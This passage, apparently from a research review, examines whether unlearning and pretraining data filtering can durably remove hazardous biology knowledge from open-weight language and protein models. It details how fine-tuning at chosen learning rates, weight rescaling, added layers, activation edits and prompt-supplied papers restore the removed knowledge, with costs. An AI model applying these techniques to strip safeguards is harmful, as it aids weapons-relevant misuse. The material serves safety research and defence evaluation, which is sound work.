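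The largest model Lee and colleagues tested was Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion weights. They didn't have enough compute to run the full procedure on it, so they trained on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the amount used to pretrain it. The full procedure would have used 20–35%, or 400 to 700 billion tokens. UNDO still slowed the return of WMDP knowledge in all their tests, but the model lost 4.9 points on MMLU, and the overall trade-off was no better than that of other tamper-resistant methods. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the MMLU score ended at 25%, which is chance.

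For the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 that Eldan and Russinovich used, 20–35% of pretraining would be about 37,000 to 64,000 GPU-hours, while their fine-tuning took one. If similar shares apply to the models of late 2026, durable removal by this route would take a substantial fraction of the compute needed to pretrain the model again. Few developers would pay for that just to add a safeguard to a model in the 3-trillion-weight class, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. But developers often distil a large model into a smaller, cheaper one anyway. Suppressing the large model first would then add little to the cost, though it would protect only the smaller model.

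### Can hidden knowledge get through?

A student may learn more than its training text seems to contain. In *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025), a teacher memorised arbitrary facts. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for some of those facts also got some of the others right. The experiment didn't involve suppression, but it shows that probabilities can carry facts about examples the student never saw.

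Work on "subliminal learning" raises the worry that training can make steering permanent by accident. If a developer trains a teacher model to prefer a certain animal and has it write lists of numbers, a student model trained on those lists can acquire the preference. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains this as the student learning a steering vector, a fixed shift in its activations, so that it behaves as if someone were steering it.

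The effect is strongest if teacher and student start from the same weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argued in August that this was necessary. In October, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that it isn't, although it makes a large difference. When the same model was teacher and student, the student's preference for the animal exceeded that of every control in 97% of runs, and the median rise in the animal's probability among those runs was 35.3 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different order of training data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

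This favours fully random students over UNDO's damaged copies, which keep part of the teacher's weights. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) examines the theory that a student that starts close enough to its teacher will acquire the teacher's traits. However, these experiments concern preferences, and a preference for owls is much simpler than a working knowledge of virology. The relearning tests by Lee and colleagues are more direct evidence about knowledge. In those tests, students with random starting weights gained little or no head start from a teacher that still had the knowledge hidden in its weights.

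## How much effort brings removed knowledge back?

Researchers test how durable a removal is by fine-tuning the model on the removed subject, as an attacker would. They record how much training it takes for the model's score on a test such as WMDP to return to a chosen level. If the subject was removed by unlearning after training, the score usually returns to that level within about a hundred steps. In one large 2025 study, models trained without the material resisted fine-tuning for far longer, but experiments from 2026 have cast doubt on how general that result is.

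Researchers measure the effort in training steps or tokens. At each step, the training program reads a batch of examples and updates the weights once. Batch sizes range from four exam questions in one experiment below to about 30,000 tokens in another, so step counts from different studies are only roughly comparable. Each count is also an upper limit on what an attacker needs, since a better attack might take fewer steps.

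### Unlearning wears off within tens of steps

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues tried to undo a range of published defences on Llama-3.1-8B in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (February 2026). They used five learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights) and ran each attack three times. An attack ended when the model scored 60% on WMDP's biology questions, or after 510 steps. The table includes circuit breaking, a relative of RMU that pushes the activations for harmful text away from their original direction.

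| Defence | Score before the attack | Steps to 60%, lowest learning rate | Steps to 60%, four higher rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 93 | 10–30 |
| RMU | 25.9% | Not reached in 510 | 23–40 |
| Circuit breaking | 25.1% | At least 300 | 23–33 |
| NPO | 28.2% | Not reached in 510 | 40–66 |
| TAR | 29.0% | Not reached in 510 | 66–126 |

Even the undefended model needed some training to reach 60%, probably because the training partly teaches the model how to handle the questions, so the first row is the right baseline. At the four higher learning rates, the attacker needed 10 to 13 more steps against RMU than against no defence, and 46 to 96 more against TAR, which rehearses the attack during training.

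At the lowest learning rate, by contrast, the TAR model still scored only 30.7% after 510 steps. Someone who tested TAR only at that rate could accurately report that it withstands 500 steps of fine-tuning, which is about what Tamirisa and colleagues designed it to do. But attackers choose their own learning rate, and trying five takes little extra work. A weak attack might also explain why RMU looked more resistant in the gradient-sealing experiments.

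Defences tend to look stronger in their developers' tests than in outsiders' tests. Papers that introduce a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but the best resistance outside testers have found is several hundred steps, according to a review by Casper and colleagues cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). This gap can arise without any cheating, because a team that has spent months on a defence has less reason than an outsider to keep searching for a setting that breaks it.

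### What happens when the attacker tries many settings?

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to automate that search. It tests whether models keep refusing harmful requests, rather than whether removed knowledge comes back. For each combination of model and attack, it tries 40 sets of training options and keeps the one that produces the most harmful answers.

An attack counts as successful only if the model loses no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without this condition, some attacks would count even though they badly damaged the model. In one case, Qwen3-8B agreed to harmful requests, but its MMLU-Pro accuracy had fallen from 59% to 18%, so its help would have been of little use.

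The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether an answer complies, how specific it is and how convincing. The 21 models tested had up to 8 billion weights, and five were versions of Llama-3-8B with published defences built in. For every one of the 21, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74. TAR did best among the five, lowering the worst case by 0.12 compared with the undefended model. However, the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before anyone attacked it, compared with about 45% for the original. (Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.)

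The team then applied seven defences themselves to three models, with similarly poor results. Some defences did better against a deliberately weak attack with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful examples. After some tuning, a defence called Booster lowered Qwen3-8B's harmfulness under that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences may therefore be worth having against accidents, such as a few bad examples in a company's own training data. Accidents matter because fine-tuning on harmless data also made the models more harmful.

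Larger models were no safer. In a smaller set of runs, fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples brought Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93 and Qwen3-32B to 0.86. Some safeguards also fail without training. A user can alter the activations while the model runs, which restores much of the knowledge RMU hides and weakens refusals.

### Deep Ignorance: models that never saw the material

If fine-tuning brings knowledge back quickly because the knowledge was still in the weights, a model that never had it should be much harder to teach. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several language models from scratch, some with text on dangerous biology and some without. The team came mainly from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and AISI.

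Their filter had two stages:

1. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific papers related to the WMDP biology questions. The program searched every training document for these terms. About 92% of the documents passed without further checks.
2. A small classifier read the documents that contained two or more of the terms and decided which to remove. The team had trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents, so that it could tell a paper on enhancing viruses from an ordinary biology text.

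The word search takes little computation, and the classifier runs only on what the search flags, so filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The filtering took a day and a half on 80 graphics processors.

Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens in a main phase, then 50 billion in a final phase with more specialist and instructional text. The "strong" filter removed every document the word search flagged, without using the classifier. That was 8.4% of documents in the main phase and 9.4% in the final phase. The "weak" filter worked the same way in the main phase but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 5.0%.

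O'Brien and colleagues also found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, which takes no knowledge of biology, so they made two stricter versions of the test. The first removed every question that three other models all guessed correctly from the answer options alone, leaving 868. The second showed the model the question with one answer at a time and took the answer it rated most probable as its choice.

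On the version with separate answers, the filtered models scored at chance level. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than one protected by circuit breaking. The team found no loss on MMLU with its biology subjects excluded, or on tests of common sense and reading, but warned that removing so much text could have effects that such tests don't detect.

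For the main attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the 24,453 papers, going through the whole set twice, for a total of about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They ran four versions of the attack, two that updated all the weights and two that trained a small set of added ones. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after more than ten times as much training as the earlier defences could withstand.

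In a second experiment, which may matter more in practice, the team fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text that had nothing to do with bioweapons. The model protected by circuit breaking soon recovered its biology knowledge, but the filtered models' scores did not change. An attacker can therefore undo circuit breaking without any dangerous material, but has to supply the missing knowledge to undo filtering.

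But these models were fairly weak. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the standard WMDP questions, not far above the score from always picking the longest answer. Filtering therefore had only a modest amount of knowledge to keep out, and it isn't clear how the result carries over to models that score 80%.

### Filtered models can still read

A model that doesn't know a fact can still use it if it's in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without its abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt.

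Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, because it disrupts how the model processes text on the subject, wherever the text comes from. But when the attackers fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract, no combination of defences stopped them.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker lacks. O'Brien and colleagues expect the model to add little for someone who can find the right paper, since that person can also read it. That seems right when the attacker needs one fact from one abstract. A more capable model might add more, for instance by combining twenty papers or by explaining a method to someone who can't follow it. The experiment didn't test either of these uses.

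A company that hosts a filtered model could use the same property by keeping the sensitive documents in a separate database and letting the model retrieve them only for approved users.

Besides withholding dangerous knowledge from the model, O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching it falsehoods. They had another model rewrite the dangerous papers with wrong information and added the rewritten papers to the last phase of training. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering, and the false papers often raised the WMDP score. The team suspects that they made the model familiar enough with biology to guess better.

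### The same model, written differently

In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues used the published models to challenge the Deep Ignorance result in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They showed that how fast a model relearns depends partly on how its weights happen to be written down.

A model with two weights, whose output is their product $a \times b$, again shows why. The pairs (2, 3) and (6, 1) both give 6, so nobody could tell the two models apart by using them. Fine-tuning changes each weight in proportion to the other one. If training pushes the output up with a step size of 0.1, then

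$$(2,\,3) \to (2.3,\,3.2), \qquad 2.3 \times 3.2 = 7.36$$

$$(6,\,1) \to (6.1,\,1.6), \qquad 6.1 \times 1.6 = 9.76$$

After one step, the second model's output has risen almost three times as much as the first's. Real language models also contain weights that affect the output only through their products, so anyone with the file can rescale them without changing what the model writes. Rescaling takes one pass over those weights and needs no data or training.

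Rosati and colleagues rewrote the strongly filtered model to make it learn faster and the unfiltered model to make it learn slower. They fine-tuned all versions on 1,172 of the WMDP biology questions, in 293 updates of four questions each, and kept 100 other questions for testing. The table shows averages over three runs, which differed only in the order of the questions.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on the 100 new questions | Updates to reach 60% on training questions |
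|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as published | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, as published | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn slower | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

On the training questions, the rewritten filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one. The slowed model, in the last row, had read all the biology that the filter kept from the published filtered model, yet it relearned more slowly than that model did. So slow relearning doesn't prove that the knowledge is absent.

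Rosati and colleagues conclude that the original results are artefacts of the way the weights were written, and that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance. These conclusions go further than their evidence supports.

First, the attack was short. The original study's attack ran for more than thirty times as many steps, and its steps were much larger. A model that improves faster at first might still level off below the unfiltered one.

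Second, the re-test used the full set of WMDP questions, including those a model can answer by guessing. The published filtered model ended at 45.3% on new questions, about the score it would get by always picking the longest answer, so it may have learned hardly any biology in 293 updates. The rewritten model reached 54.0%, which that shortcut alone doesn't explain, though other shortcuts may.

Third, the rewritten filtered model was still 6 points behind on new questions. A score on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so both this gap and the 9 points that the filtered model gained from the rewriting could be due to chance.

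Finally, the table compares a filtered model at its improved speed with an unfiltered model at its ordinary speed, because nobody sped up the unfiltered model. If the same rewriting also makes the unfiltered model faster, then filtering still adds to the attacker's effort.

Repeating the 10,000-step attack on sped-up copies of both models, using the stricter questions, would settle most of this. Until then, it seems reasonable to accept that filtering helps but to treat the 10,000-step figure as specific to one kind of attack.

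The earlier test by Rosati and colleagues points the same way. It included the strongly filtered model with its weights as published. At one learning rate the model reached only 47.6% after 510 steps, but at a rate three times as high it reached 60% after about 126. At that higher rate, the TAR version of Llama took 66 steps and the RMU version 23. Filtering still came out ahead, but by a factor of two over TAR, not by orders of magnitude. (Llama is a different and better model, so this comparison is loose.)

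Rewriting can also undo much of the protection from unlearning. In the October paper by Rosati and colleagues, a very small language model unlearned how to recognise two categories of news article. Relearning them took 280 steps before the rewriting and 25 after it, in a single run. In the same experiment, a model that had never learned the categories needed about 75 steps, fewer than the unlearned model needed before the rewriting, so relearning speed is apparently a poor measure of how much knowledge is left.

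A developer can use the same technique before release. Rosati and colleagues' method, SpecDef, rescales some of the weights so much that ordinary fine-tuning ruins the model. The rescaling doesn't change the model's output before fine-tuning, and protecting ten layers of a 20-billion-weight model takes under 15 seconds. At a strong enough setting, every attack they tried on Llama-3.1-8B, at every learning rate, failed within about ten steps. But they showed that an attacker who understands the method can reverse it by making the model somewhat larger. They recommend it for preventing accidents and casual misuse, but not for stopping a determined attacker.

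### Suppressing a subject throughout training

Filtering documents out of the training data keeps a model from learning what they contain, but doesn't make that knowledge harder to teach it later. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to do both. They trained models on filtered text and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, added one step of gradient ascent on the documents the filter had removed.

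Gradient ascent by itself ruins a finished model. Here, the ordinary training steps between the ascent steps probably repair most of the damage to other subjects, but the filtered text contains nothing that would restore the removed one. Glarou and Jaggi compared plain gradient ascent with six other, more refined ways to suppress a subject and found that it gave the best balance between durability and general ability.

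They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the most medical 20% of the training text. They measured how many tokens of medical papers each model had to be trained on before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table gives the results in millions of tokens.

| Model size (weights) | Filtering only | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression | Suppression ÷ filtering |
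|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20 |

Suppression's advantage grew with model size, while RMU added little at any size. The largest suppressed model predicted general text almost as well as an unfiltered one. It lost some ability in biology, the subject closest to the removed knowledge, but less than the RMU model did.

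The twentyfold increase started from a tiny amount of text. The papers in the Deep Ignorance attack averaged about 6,000 tokens, so 0.10 million tokens is about 16 papers and 2.09 million is about 335. For the largest model, 2.09 million tokens was 0.01% of the tokens it was trained on. Glarou and Jaggi call these budgets small, and every model they tested eventually caught up. They trained each model only once, so some of the growth with model size could be due to chance.

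Filtering failed after 16 papers here but withstood 24,453 papers, read twice, in Deep Ignorance, because the two studies measured different things. A model gets better at predicting medical papers as soon as it picks up their vocabulary and style, which takes few examples. To answer a WMDP question, it must have learned a particular fact. Glarou and Jaggi also tested medical questions, and the suppressed model still scored below the filtered one on those after a longer attack. By then, however, a model trained with a finer filter, which hides individual medical words instead of whole documents, scored as badly as the suppressed model.

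### Protein models: 80 dollars

Biologists also use models trained on proteins instead of prose. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, and a model can learn to predict missing letters the way a language model predicts words. These models help design drugs and vaccines, but they could also help someone alter a virus. Developers usually publish the weights, and the models are small enough for many laboratories to retrain.

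In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained ESM-2 models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on data without viral proteins. The filtered models were worse at predicting missing parts of viral proteins, the effects of mutations, and which distant parts of a protein touch each other. Performance fell most for viruses that infect humans and was largely unaffected for non-viral proteins. Strict filtering worked better in larger models.

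Fine-tuning on proteins from the removed virus families then restored the lost performance. This cost more for larger models, but even the largest needed only about $80 of graphics processor time. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) calls filtering effective and selective, but "not necessarily durable". AISI also notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason it is safe to publish a model's weights. The low cost of restoring the performance weakens that argument considerably.

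An earlier paper on biological models, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, similarly reports that fine-tuning quickly restored excluded knowledge in some cases. The filtered models' activations may already have contained some of the dangerous information before fine-tuning, in a form that a simple classifier could detect. A model that has learned how proteins or genes work in general probably needs few examples to extend that knowledge to viruses.

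The training data may also explain the difference from Deep Ignorance. The model trains directly on protein sequences, and public databases hold many viral ones. There is no comparable database of clear, correct and complete texts on how to make a biological weapon.

### What does tampering cost?

The computing power for these attacks is cheap. The main Deep Ignorance attack took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, or 34 processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of 3 dollars per processor-hour, the attack would cost about 100 dollars, or one cent per step. At that rate, the 23 to 126 steps that undid RMU, NPO and TAR would cost around a dollar or less, and a few thousand steps would cost tens of dollars.

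Training costs grow roughly in proportion to the number of weights in use, so the same attack on a model with 70 billion weights would cost about 1,000 dollars. An attacker who doesn't know the best settings also has to search for them. Forty attempts at the full attack on the smaller model would cost about 4,000 dollars, although most bad settings become obvious early in a run. These sums are still small compared with the cost of training a model, and many individuals could afford them.

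O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 training steps "is not a very large amount". Anyone able to run 100 steps already has the hardware, software and skill to run more. They think data will be the larger obstacle. The WMDP questions and collections of papers cost more than $200,000 to make, and they cover only material that is related to the dangerous knowledge but less harmful. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that collecting good training data could take an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time.

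If this is right, it is the best argument for filtering over unlearning. The cost of data is an obstacle to an attacker only when the model lacks the knowledge. If unlearning has only hidden the knowledge, unrelated text can be enough to bring it back, as the Wikipedia experiment showed for circuit breaking, so the attacker doesn't have to spend tens of thousands on data.

But getting the data may be easier than these figures suggest. The 200,000 dollars paid for questions and documents that specialists had to design or select. An attacker might manage with cruder data, though nobody knows how good it has to be. In the re-test, about 1,200 exam questions were enough to raise scores, although some of the gain may have come from better guessing. Once someone has collected the documents, others can also copy them.

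An attacker who has good documents may not need to fine-tune, because a filtered model can use them from its prompt. In that case, how many fine-tuning steps the model can resist hardly matters. The public's protection then depends on how hard the documents are to find, which the model's developer can't control.

The remaining obstacle is skill, and the amount required is probably falling. TamperBench runs all its attacks from a single script, which developers need to test a model before release, but which also means that software is no obstacle to an attacker. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that AI systems that write and run code could help people strip the safeguards from open-weight biological models, and considers data filtering a way to slow or deter adversaries, not to block them. Software can't easily replace scientific judgement. An attacker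 without it can run the fine-tuning but may not be able to tell whether the training documents or the model's answers are correct.

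## What can removal guarantee, and for which harms?

Fine-tuning experiments measure how quickly a particular attack succeeds, but they can't rule out a faster one. A developer who publishes weights would like a proof that undoing the removal takes at least a certain amount of work. No method described so far comes with such a proof against an attacker who understands the method, and two theorems from 2026 explain why the obvious ways to get one fail. A user may not need to undo the removal at all, because a model can use information in its prompt.

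How well removal is likely to work also depends on the harm. The best candidates are facts that a model can't work out from anything else it has learned, and rudeness is among the worst.

### A lower bound on the attacker's work

In their October 2026 paper, Rosati and colleagues write the desired guarantee as a formula. An attack $A$ specifies which weights the attacker trains, with which algorithm, with what step sizes and on which examples. Starting from the released weights $\theta$, it produces new weights $\theta_1$, $\theta_2$ and so on. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's average loss on the harmful data, the hitting time is the number of updates before the expected loss falls to a threshold $\epsilon$:

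$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; A) = \min\{\,t : \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)] \le \epsilon\,\}$$

If the loss never gets that low, the hitting time is infinite. Attackers choose the attack that suits them best, so the guarantee has to hold for the fastest attack in a stated class $\mathcal{A}$:

$$B(\gamma) \;\le\; \min_{A \in \mathcal{A}} \tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; A)$$

$B$ is the promised number of updates, and the developer can measure $\gamma$ in the model before publishing it. Any model that starts above the threshold needs at least one update, so the promise is informative only if $B$ is greater than 1.

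The $B$ a developer can promise depends heavily on the class of attacks. For TAR, $B$ could be more than 510 if the class contains only the lowest of the five learning rates in the earlier tests, but at most about 66 if it contains all five. A better attack might lower it further. Each successful attack lowers the highest $B$ a developer could honestly promise, but testing can't prove that any promise is safe, even if every attack fails.

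The formula counts only training updates. If attackers can prepare the weights before training, the attacker class has to allow for that preparation, and the effort it takes must be estimated separately. The class should also exclude anyone who can afford to train a comparable model from scratch, since no safeguard in the published weights affects them.

### What exact unlearning promises instead

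Privacy research already has a rigorous guarantee for removing a training record's influence from a model, though not for removing harm. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard definition. Suppose a hospital patient asks a company to remove their record from a model. Training involves random choices, so retraining without the record could produce many different models, some more likely than others. Unlearning is exact if it could produce the same models with the same probabilities. SISA achieves this by going back to a copy of the model trained without the record. Certified unlearning allows the probabilities to differ, but only within a proven limit.

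Exact unlearning is the right guarantee for the patient because their record no longer influences the model. It is a much weaker guarantee for dangerous knowledge. If ten other documents contain the same fact, an exactly unlearned model still retains it, and the definition also allows the model to infer the fact from related ones. Exact unlearning also doesn't limit how fast the model can relearn what was removed, since a model retrained without that data might learn it very quickly.

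A developer who wants a model to know nothing about building weapons also faces the problem that nobody can list all the training documents responsible for that knowledge. Shumailov and colleagues therefore treat unlearning for content regulation as a separate task, defined by what the model should be unable to do.

### A model with no information that recovers in one step

Rosati and colleagues show that removing all trace of a subject from a model doesn't guarantee that the model will be slow to learn it again. They measure what is left by mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity helps someone guess another, and is zero when it doesn't help at all.

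Anyone can rewrite a model's weights so that it gives the same output but learns faster or slower. This doesn't change the mutual information, so a bound that depends only on mutual information must give the same minimum number of updates for every version of the model. That minimum can't be higher than the number the fastest-learning version needs.

Such a bound would still be useful if even the fastest version were slow. Their counterexample is a model with a single weight $a$. The input $X$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the right answer $Y$ equals $X$, and the model's output is $aX$. The developer releases the model with $a = 0$, so its output is always 0 and contains no information about the answer. If $a$ has also never been trained, the weight contains no information about any harmful dataset either.

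An attacker now trains the model on a few correct answers. Because $X^2 = 1$, the loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(aX - X)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$$

At $a = 0$ the slope is −1, so one gradient step of size 1 moves $a$ to 1, where the loss is zero. A bound based only on information can't guarantee that a model like this needs more than one update. The model learns in one step because the input already contains the answer and only the connection is missing. In a language model, a general understanding of biology might play the same role as the input does here.

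A model can also have zero information and not learn at all. Suppose the output is $abX$. With $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, one step again brings the loss to zero. With both weights at 0, both gradients are zero, so ordinary gradient descent never changes them. An unlearning program that only tries to make the output zero could end at either point. Even the second point offers little protection, because an attacker can first set both weights to 0.001. The weights then roughly double at each step, and after ten steps the loss has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.03.

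Conversely, a model can contain all the information while its output barely shows it. Suppose a model has a single weight, which starts at 0 and is also its output. A harmful example moves the weight halfway towards +1 or −1, depending on the answer, and each safe example moves it halfway back to 0. If the harmful example comes last, the weight ends at 0.5 or −0.5. If three safe examples follow it, the weight ends at 0.0625 or −0.0625. The sign reveals the answer in both cases, so the weight holds the same information. But if each of the attacker's steps halves the distance to the target, getting within 0.1 of it takes three steps in the first case and four in the second. In experiments with Pythia-160M, a small language model, recovery also tended to be faster when the target data had appeared later in training.

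Another experiment with Pythia-160M shows that an attacker can easily undo some apparent protection. Rosati and colleagues froze the model, attached a new output layer that contained no information about the task, and multiplied the signals entering that layer by different factors. Larger factors led to faster learning. Multiplying the signals by $s$ has exactly the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by $s^2$, so if small signals slow the learning, an attacker only has to raise the learning rate.

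The theorem doesn't rule out guarantees that use more than information. Rosati and colleagues say that unlearning and filtering may still slow an attack, but a proof would need to bound the attacker's progress at every training step, not only describe the model at release. They derive conditions under which an attack must succeed within a certain number of updates, but a developer needs conditions under which it can't. It's also unclear what happens with training algorithms that behave the same however the weights are written.

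If a model lacks harmful information, that can guarantee some protection against an attacker who lacks it too. Suppose a secret document contains a random ten-digit code, and nothing in the model's training depends on it. Then no fine-tuning on other text can give the model better than a one in ten billion chance of guessing the code. The one-step attack works because the attacker already has correct answers to train on. Real hazardous knowledge isn't random, so the guarantee applies only to the extent that the knowledge can't be inferred from other information.

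### Why an attacker can undo slow training

Some defences try to slow the attacker's training. In their February 2026 paper, Rosati and colleagues consider three ways to do this. A developer could place the model at a point from which training can't easily improve it, but such points are rare in large networks and hard to find. The developer could move the weights far from where the attacker wants them, but a pretrained model is usually already close to weights that suit a new task. The remaining option is to change the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply its slope changes when the weights move.

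For example, with a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}L\theta^2$, where $L$ is the curvature, a gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies the weight $\theta$ by $1 - \eta L$. With $L = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the weight shrinks by 10% per step and training works. With $L = 1{,}000$, the same step size multiplies the weight by −99 each time, and training diverges. To prevent this, the attacker has to use a step size smaller than 0.002. If the curvature is high enough, any step size that avoids divergence is too small to have a numerical effect.

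SpecDef raises the curvature by making some weight matrices stretch their input enormously and adding layers that shrink the result back. Under standard assumptions about the other parts of the network, Rosati and colleagues prove that changing the weight matrices is the only way to raise the curvature without limit while keeping the output the same.

They then show that an attacker can undo it by replacing a layer that stretches its input by a factor of a million with three layers that each stretch it by a factor of 100. The output is the same, but no layer has an extreme factor any more. In general, if a network has $n$ layers and the largest factor is $M$, an attacker can lower the largest factor to $M^{1/k}$ by adding at most $(k-1)n$ layers, which leaves the network with at most $k$ times as many layers as before.

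The test used a version of Llama-3.1-8B with one protected layer. Without protection, the model took 80 updates to relearn the biology in WMDP.

| Multiplier used by the defender | Layers the attacker had to add | Multiplier per layer afterwards | Updates to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 316 | 130 |
| 1 million | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 billion | 3 | 178 | 30 |

With fewer added layers, the training ruined the model. In every run, training worked when the multiplier per layer was 316 or less and failed when it was 1,000 or more. Raising the total multiplier from 100,000 to a billion therefore meant the attacker had to add only two more layers.

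Protecting every layer is a bigger obstacle to attackers. Doing so more than doubled the number of weights in SmolLM2, a model with 360 million weights, so people who don't want to tamper with the model would also have to run a larger one. To undo the protection, the attacker had to make the protected model about 4 times larger when the multiplier was 100,000, 6 times larger when it was 1 million, and 10 times larger when it was 10 million. In the last case, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. For a model with trillions of weights, a tenfold increase could stop many attackers, but not a government.

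The result applies to any defence that works only by slowing convergence, and it assumes that the attacker knows how to reverse the defence. It seems largely not to apply to data filtering, because filtering changes how much the attacker has to teach the model. Rosati and colleagues suggest looking for stronger guarantees in cryptography, secure hardware and architectural changes.

Casper and colleagues describe three possible routes to a firmer guarantee and their limits. Tying a model to particular chips requires specialised, secure hardware. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers, currently works only for models with tens of millions of weights. A developer can also keep some layers on its own servers, but attackers may be able to reconstruct those layers if the hidden part is small. All three routes prevent users from running the full model independently,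 so Casper and colleagues don't count them as open-weight releases in the usual sense.

### What if the prompt supplies the knowledge?

A bound on training updates does not protect against a user who restores removed knowledge through the prompt, without any training. Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning" and illustrate it with animals. Suppose a model has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. Even if the developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, the model retains the concept of a cat, and it still needs "big" and "striped" for zebras. A user can then write that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again.

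In symbols, if $M$ is the original model, $\hat M$ the unlearned one and $\hat X$ the questions about the removed subject, the user looks for a prompt such that

$$\hat M(\text{prompt} + \hat X) \approx M(\hat X)$$

Exact unlearning doesn't stop a model from learning a removed concept from a prompt. A model that never encountered the word "tiger" can still follow an explanation of what a tiger is. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of a developer who removes every mention of the word "bomb". A user could still describe a substance with the right properties under another name, and a model that knows enough chemistry may work out the rest. Removing the chemistry would prevent this but make the model useless for chemistry schoolwork.

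They conclude that unlearning needs filters on requests and responses to back it up, which only a host can enforce. Filters also have trouble with a user who splits a dangerous task into several harmless-looking questions. Even a refusal can help such a user by confirming that a recipe is worth pursuing.

*UnUnlearning* makes its argument without experiments, but the Deep Ignorance tests support it. The filtered models could answer questions about biology when the prompt contained the relevant abstract. Tse and colleagues consider filtering one of the most durable defences available, but they accept that it has the same limit when models have search and other tools.

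This weakens removal less when the user has to supply more information. One sentence is enough to describe the tiger because the model already knows all the concepts in it. If a developer has removed most of virology, the user may have to find a textbook's worth of explanation and give it to the model. A model without that knowledge may also be worse at helping the user find it. Human specialists are better than other people at finding answers to technical questions on the web, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of language models. They know of no direct test in large models, so how much protection this gives is still unknown.

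### Can a developer remove toxicity?

Casper and colleagues reviewed other teams' experiments and concluded that filtering training data has a lasting effect when it removes a whole scientific field, but not when it removes toxicity. Filtering out narrower scientific topics didn't give lasting protection either, and one attempt to filter the training data of gpt-oss was ineffective. The studies used different models and filters, and developers often don't publish how much text they removed, so the evidence suggests this pattern but doesn't firmly establish it.

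In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied what happens inside a 24-layer version of GPT-2 when training makes it less toxic. Part of each layer contains 4,096 pairs of vectors, which they call keys and values (these are not the keys and values that PPLM changes). The better the current activations match a key, the more of the paired value the layer adds to them. Lee, Bai and colleagues found that some values push the model towards swearwords and insults. To find these values, they trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's activations, then looked for values that pointed in the same direction as the classifier's weight vector.

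They then trained the model with DPO (direct preference optimisation), which makes it prefer the better of two responses. They created 24,576 pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences, using PPLM in reverse to write the toxic one in each pair. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

The toxic values were almost unchanged afterwards. Many tiny changes across the layers had shifted the activations so that they no longer matched the toxic keys. Lee and colleagues reversed this effect by multiplying seven of the model's roughly 98,000 keys by ten. The score went back up to 0.458, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. This took no training, so the formal definition's hitting time doesn't apply.

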